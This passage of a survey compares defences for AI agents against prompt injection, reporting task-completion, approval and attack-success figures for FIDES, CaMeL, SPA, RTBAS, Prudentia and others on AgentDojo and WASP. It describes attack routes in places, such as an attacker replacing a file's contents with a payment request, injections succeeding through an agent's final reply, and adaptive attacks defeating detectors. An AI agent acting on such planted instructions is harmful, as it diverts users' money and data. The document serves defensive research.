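FIDES reduces the number of tasks an agent completes in two ways. Hiding text from the planner makes its job harder, which lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate by 23.7 percentage points even with the checks off. GPT-4o could use the quarantined model properly but didn't do so consistently, and it mixed up variable names. Turning the checks on lowered the rate by another 10.6 points.

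Hiding still helps when the checks are on. The basic loop loses 42.4 points with the checks on, because almost any email or file it reads makes its context untrusted, and it ends up 8 points below FIDES. Travel is the exception, where the basic loop completed 73 per cent of tasks with checks and FIDES only 41 per cent. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as nobody receives data they aren't entitled to, so the checks rarely blocked them.

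Costa and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that, like GPT-4o, is now old. With o1, hiding lowered the score by 6.3 points, less than with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction quotes this figure without naming the model, so it is easy to mistake for the GPT-4o result. The checks lowered the score by about 17 points, up from 10.6 with GPT-4o, and FIDES finished at 61 per cent. The checks probably had a larger effect because o1 handled more of the tasks in which the agent has to act on untrusted text, and the checks then refused the action.

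### When the next action depends on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues sorted the user tasks by what the planner needs to know. In some, the planner can pass hidden text along by name. In others, a quarantined model has to read the text, but the planner can still choose its tool calls without seeing the answer. In the rest, the right tool calls depend on what the text says.

| Environment | Names are enough | Quarantined model needed | Calls depend on the text | Completed by FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | Completed by FIDES with checks, o1 |
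|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

A planner that made no mistakes would complete every task in which the calls don't depend on untrusted text, which is 95 per cent of office tasks but only 56 per cent of banking tasks and 57 per cent of Slack tasks. With o1, FIDES reached that limit in banking and came close on Slack, so a better model would gain little there under the same policy. In office and travel tasks, most of the remaining failures are the model's mistakes, which a better model should reduce.

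In a typical banking failure, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The planner has to read the file to find out what to pay, which makes the context untrusted, so the payment tool will not run. Blocking the payment is correct given the labels, since an attacker may have edited the file.

Not every such task fails. One asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password while its context was still trusted. In one Slack task, by contrast, the planner made its context untrusted unnecessarily by fetching the list of channels, whose names were untrusted, even though the user had already named the channel.

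Much of the loss in banking comes from refusing payments so that an outsider can't direct the user's money, which has little to do with private data. An agent that only had to prevent exfiltration could allow some of these payments, though it couldn't exempt the payment tool altogether, because a payment's description can carry a secret to the recipient. The travel results still suggest that preventing leaks causes a smaller loss than preventing every consequential action an attacker might want.

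However, these figures leave out some of the tasks that robust declassification would prevent agents from completing, because the FIDES experiments ignored the labels of a call's arguments, which *SPA* also checks. On AgentDojo, SPA's label checks reduced completed tasks from 53 to 29 per cent. About 53 per cent of runs stopped at the check, typically because the plan used untrusted output from one tool as an argument to a tool that requires trusted input. Without the checks, four attacks succeeded, all targeting one banking task. With them, no attack succeeded in 949 attacked runs. The systems differ in too many ways for the 24-point drop to be a clean estimate of the effect of checking content, but that effect is probably a good deal larger than the 10.6 points that FIDES lost.

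### Other systems on the same benchmark

RTBAS, which uses a screener to pick out the relevant parts of a conversation, lost fewer tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that it completed 10 per cent fewer tasks than an undefended agent with a second language model as the screener, and 7.4 per cent fewer with a trained classifier. Slack was again the hard case, with 22 and 33 per cent of tasks completed, respectively. Many Slack tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on what it says, which the researchers consider inherently unsafe without the user's confirmation. They skipped every call that needed confirmation, so RTBAS would do better with a user present.

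*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a separate test of the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, without hidden variables. Task completion fell from 79.0 to 32.2 per cent, a larger drop than Costa and colleagues saw for the basic loop. The same agent completed 57.3 per cent of tasks under a looser policy, which checks whether the user requested an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Both policies held successful attacks to about 1 per cent of runs. In a second set of runs, which also repeated the user's request after each tool result, the few attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final reply, which neither policy covered.

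The looser policy scores the same as the context label against AgentDojo's attacks, but its guarantee is weaker. It can allow an action while an attacker's text is in the context, so its security, unlike the context label's, depends on how well the rules about sources and targets anticipate what the attacker might do.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, another recent model, turning on the policies reduced CaMeL's completed runs from 34 to 18. Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, although its label checks are always on.

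Randori can still complete these tasks because the planner may write endorsements of untrusted data into its program before it reads anything. When the researchers removed endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a payment request. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack, but they also block the same task when the file is genuine.

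| System | Environments | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop (Costa and colleagues) | All four | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | All four | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| FIDES policy, nothing hidden (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*) | All four | 79.0% | 32.2% |
| SPA (*SPA*) | All four | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
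| Randori, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | Banking | Always on | 75.0% |

With only 16 tasks, the banking figures have margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points either way. But the fall in CaMeL's score does not seem to be due to chance, because it appeared with both models and Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a system built on the programming language Haskell. On the Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

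### Counting approvals as well as tasks

All these comparisons set an agent that may never ask for help against one that acts without restriction. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this understates the benefit of label checks. Real products without labels also limit what the agent can do on its own. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, can read files by itself but asks the user before most other tool calls. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails its policy, so part of the benefit of labels is fewer interruptions.

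They therefore measure autonomy. Let n be the number of tasks and vᵢ the number of calls in task i that fail the policy and so need approval. Then

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

Task completion rate (TCR) is the share of tasks an agent completes. TCR@0 is the rate with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the rate if the user approves everything. Earlier papers in effect compared TCR@0 for the defended agent with TCR@∞ for the undefended one. Kolluri and colleagues also count the total approvals across all the tasks an agent completes.

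Their own agent, Prudentia, is FIDES with a better-informed planner and the same enforcement. The planner receives its context label, and the tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool. Before it opens a hidden variable, the planner must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text as it opens the variable, so that the context stays trusted.

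Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner reads the email without the user's endorsement, but endorsing the email takes only one approval. When no consequential call will follow, the planner can open the text without asking for approval.

The newest model in their AgentDojo tests was GPT-5, from 2025:

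| Agent | No approvals | At most one per task | No limit | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic loop with label checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks with no approvals as the agent without labels did with unlimited approvals. Averaged over AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the agent without labels required about 0.74 approvals per completed task, FIDES about 0.54 and Prudentia about 0.09. A user who completes 20 such tasks a day would answer about 15, 11 and 2 requests respectively.

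A stronger model alone helped much less. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the share of tasks completed without approvals from 50.3 to 57.1 per cent for FIDES and from 42.5 to 72.7 per cent for Prudentia. On GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES and needed three times as many approvals, so knowing the policies seems to help only a model that can plan around them.

Endorsement does concentrate the risk. Instead of seeing each of ten calls before it happens, a user who endorses an email has to notice a planted instruction among the ten items, and if they miss it, the checks will treat whatever follows as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option to declassify data in advance but left it out because whether private data may go out depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user about each release separately.

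On WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. When the agent ran without labels, attacks diverted it in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and site. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers have written. On a wider range of browser tasks, *SPIDES* averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. A simpler defence that only restricts flows between websites averaged 0.22, but it let more attacks through because it does not block those that stay within one site.

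*Bounded Agents* (2026), which is about controlling the authority that agents delegate to each other, tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's checks lowered the model's AgentDojo score by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated user granted approvals.

### People who approve too much

No real person approved calls in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful call, and the *SPIDES* evaluation assumes an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. Where the agent may ask the user for approval, the reported absence of successful attacks depends on these assumptions.

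Kolluri and colleagues cite research on security warnings and medical software alerts in which people who saw too many prompts began to approve them without thinking. *APPA* raises the same concern about mandatory approvals. The number of approvals a system requests therefore partly indicates how secure it is, since a user who gets two requests a day is more likely to read them than one who gets fifteen. The size of this effect is unknown, but it matters a great deal for comparing these systems.

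The counts are probably also too low, because they exclude tasks the agent failed. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls the policy had refused. Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to notice this and give up, but by then the user will have answered several pointless requests.

Zhong and colleagues measured unnecessary requests in 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights. An agent that asked before every call did so needlessly in 30 per cent of them. RTBAS reduced this to 8 per cent with the language-model screener and 16 per cent with the classifier. RTBAS can also tell the user what kind of private data a call would disclose, such as a card number or an address. Its description exactly matched the researchers' own for 70 per cent of calls with one screener and 57 per cent with the other, so users would often decide based on a wrong description.

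### Labelling real data

In AgentDojo, the known attacks determined the labels. A company has to work out labels from its own systems, and some are easy to get. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and that outsiders can't alter certain timestamps. It is harder to determine a message's readers. If the label lists only the sender and recipients, the checks will block releases to anyone who received the message later.

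Trust is harder still to label, because text moves between documents and its label often doesn't move with it. In one of their office tests, Zhong and colleagues labelled some text as trusted because the user had written it, but it contained a possible injection, which RTBAS did not track. They describe this as a limit of all information-flow control, whose guarantees depend on the quality of the labels and policies.

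A cautious company can mark anything doubtful as untrusted, but then more tasks are blocked or need approval. It can also run doubtful documents through an injection detector and mark those that pass as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can weaken the guarantee. If an attack got past the detector, the document would be treated as trusted everywhere, so the decision to release data would depend on the kind of guesswork that labels were meant to replace.

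Each tool also needs a policy and code to label its results, and both may have to change when the tool or its use changes. Completion rates don't measure the work of writing and updating them.

### Time, money and longer jobs

Checking a policy takes almost no time. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. The delay comes from extra calls to the model. For a GPT-4o agent, applying the FIDES policy lengthened the average run from 5.9 to 10.2 seconds.

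Kolluri and colleagues estimated that a task with GPT-4o cost about 0.7 cents using the basic loop with checks, 2.2 cents using FIDES and 4.7 cents using Prudentia, averaged over the four environments. With o4-mini, the average number of turns rose from 4.5 for the basic loop to 5.7 for FIDES and 9.6 for Prudentia. They hadn't tried to reduce the price or the number of turns, and they expect that training a model to plan around policies would eliminate many of the extra turns. RTBAS roughly doubled both the time and the price of a banking task. For most office work, a few cents and a few seconds matter less than interrupting the user.

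AgentDojo's tasks are short, and labels spread further in long ones. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of agents working on a shared job, but doesn't run a language model. In the simulation, some tool calls introduce a sensitive label, every agent keeps the labels of whatever it has read, and nothing is declassified. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or happen in a sensitive context, and compared each team with an ideal one whose agents pass data directly to whoever needs it.

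The gap between ordinary teams and the ideal widened as tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls. Teams that route messages through a coordinator did worse than fully connected ones, because the coordinator picks up the labels of everything it forwards. With four sensitive calls out of 20, a team with a single hub exceeded the ideal by about 5 percentage points and a team arranged in a ring by about 3. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread of labels. Adding agents did too, but in a fully connected team the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents.

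No arrangement prevented the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need declassification too. Their measure counts the calls a policy might block, not the tasks that would fail. A team that can declassify, or hide text as FIDES does, should do better than the simulation suggests. Still, the simulation gives reason to doubt that AgentDojo's figures apply to jobs that run for hours.

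### Whether the price is too high

The best argument against label checks comes from CaMeL's own results. CaMeL plans before it reads any untrusted data, and this alone defeated nearly every attack. With its policies off, injections succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished across the two models. Turning the policies on stopped every injection, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan would never use, so there is nothing for the labels to block. A company could reasonably keep the separation between planning and reading, drop the checks, and accept the remaining risk. If it kept the checks and recovered the lost tasks through approvals, its protection would depend on people reading approval requests carefully even when tired.

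That argument depends heavily on AgentDojo's attacks, which were written in advance without regard to the defence. A real attacker can study the system and concentrate on the 47 combinations in which the plan does contain what the attack needs. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers easily got past more than a dozen defences based on training or detection by adapting to each one. Those defences work differently from CaMeL, but the result is a reason not to treat a low score on fixed attacks as a low risk.

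Agents also now complete more tasks under enforcement than they used to. FIDES with GPT-4o completed half the tasks unaided. Prudentia with GPT-5 completed 73 per cent under the same kind of policy, and 79.5 per cent if it could ask once per task. *APPA*, which looks for a permitted way to continue after a block, completed between 64 and 91 per cent of its own test tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5 and should be better at planning within a policy.

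Better planning can't help when the user has asked the agent to do what an outsider's text says. Such requests made up 5 per cent of the office tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks, so the burden of enforcement depends mostly on the job. For an assistant that handles mail and calendars, it already looks acceptable. An agent that pays whatever bills arrive will have to keep asking the user for approval, though most people would want to check a payment to an unfamiliar account before it went out anyway.
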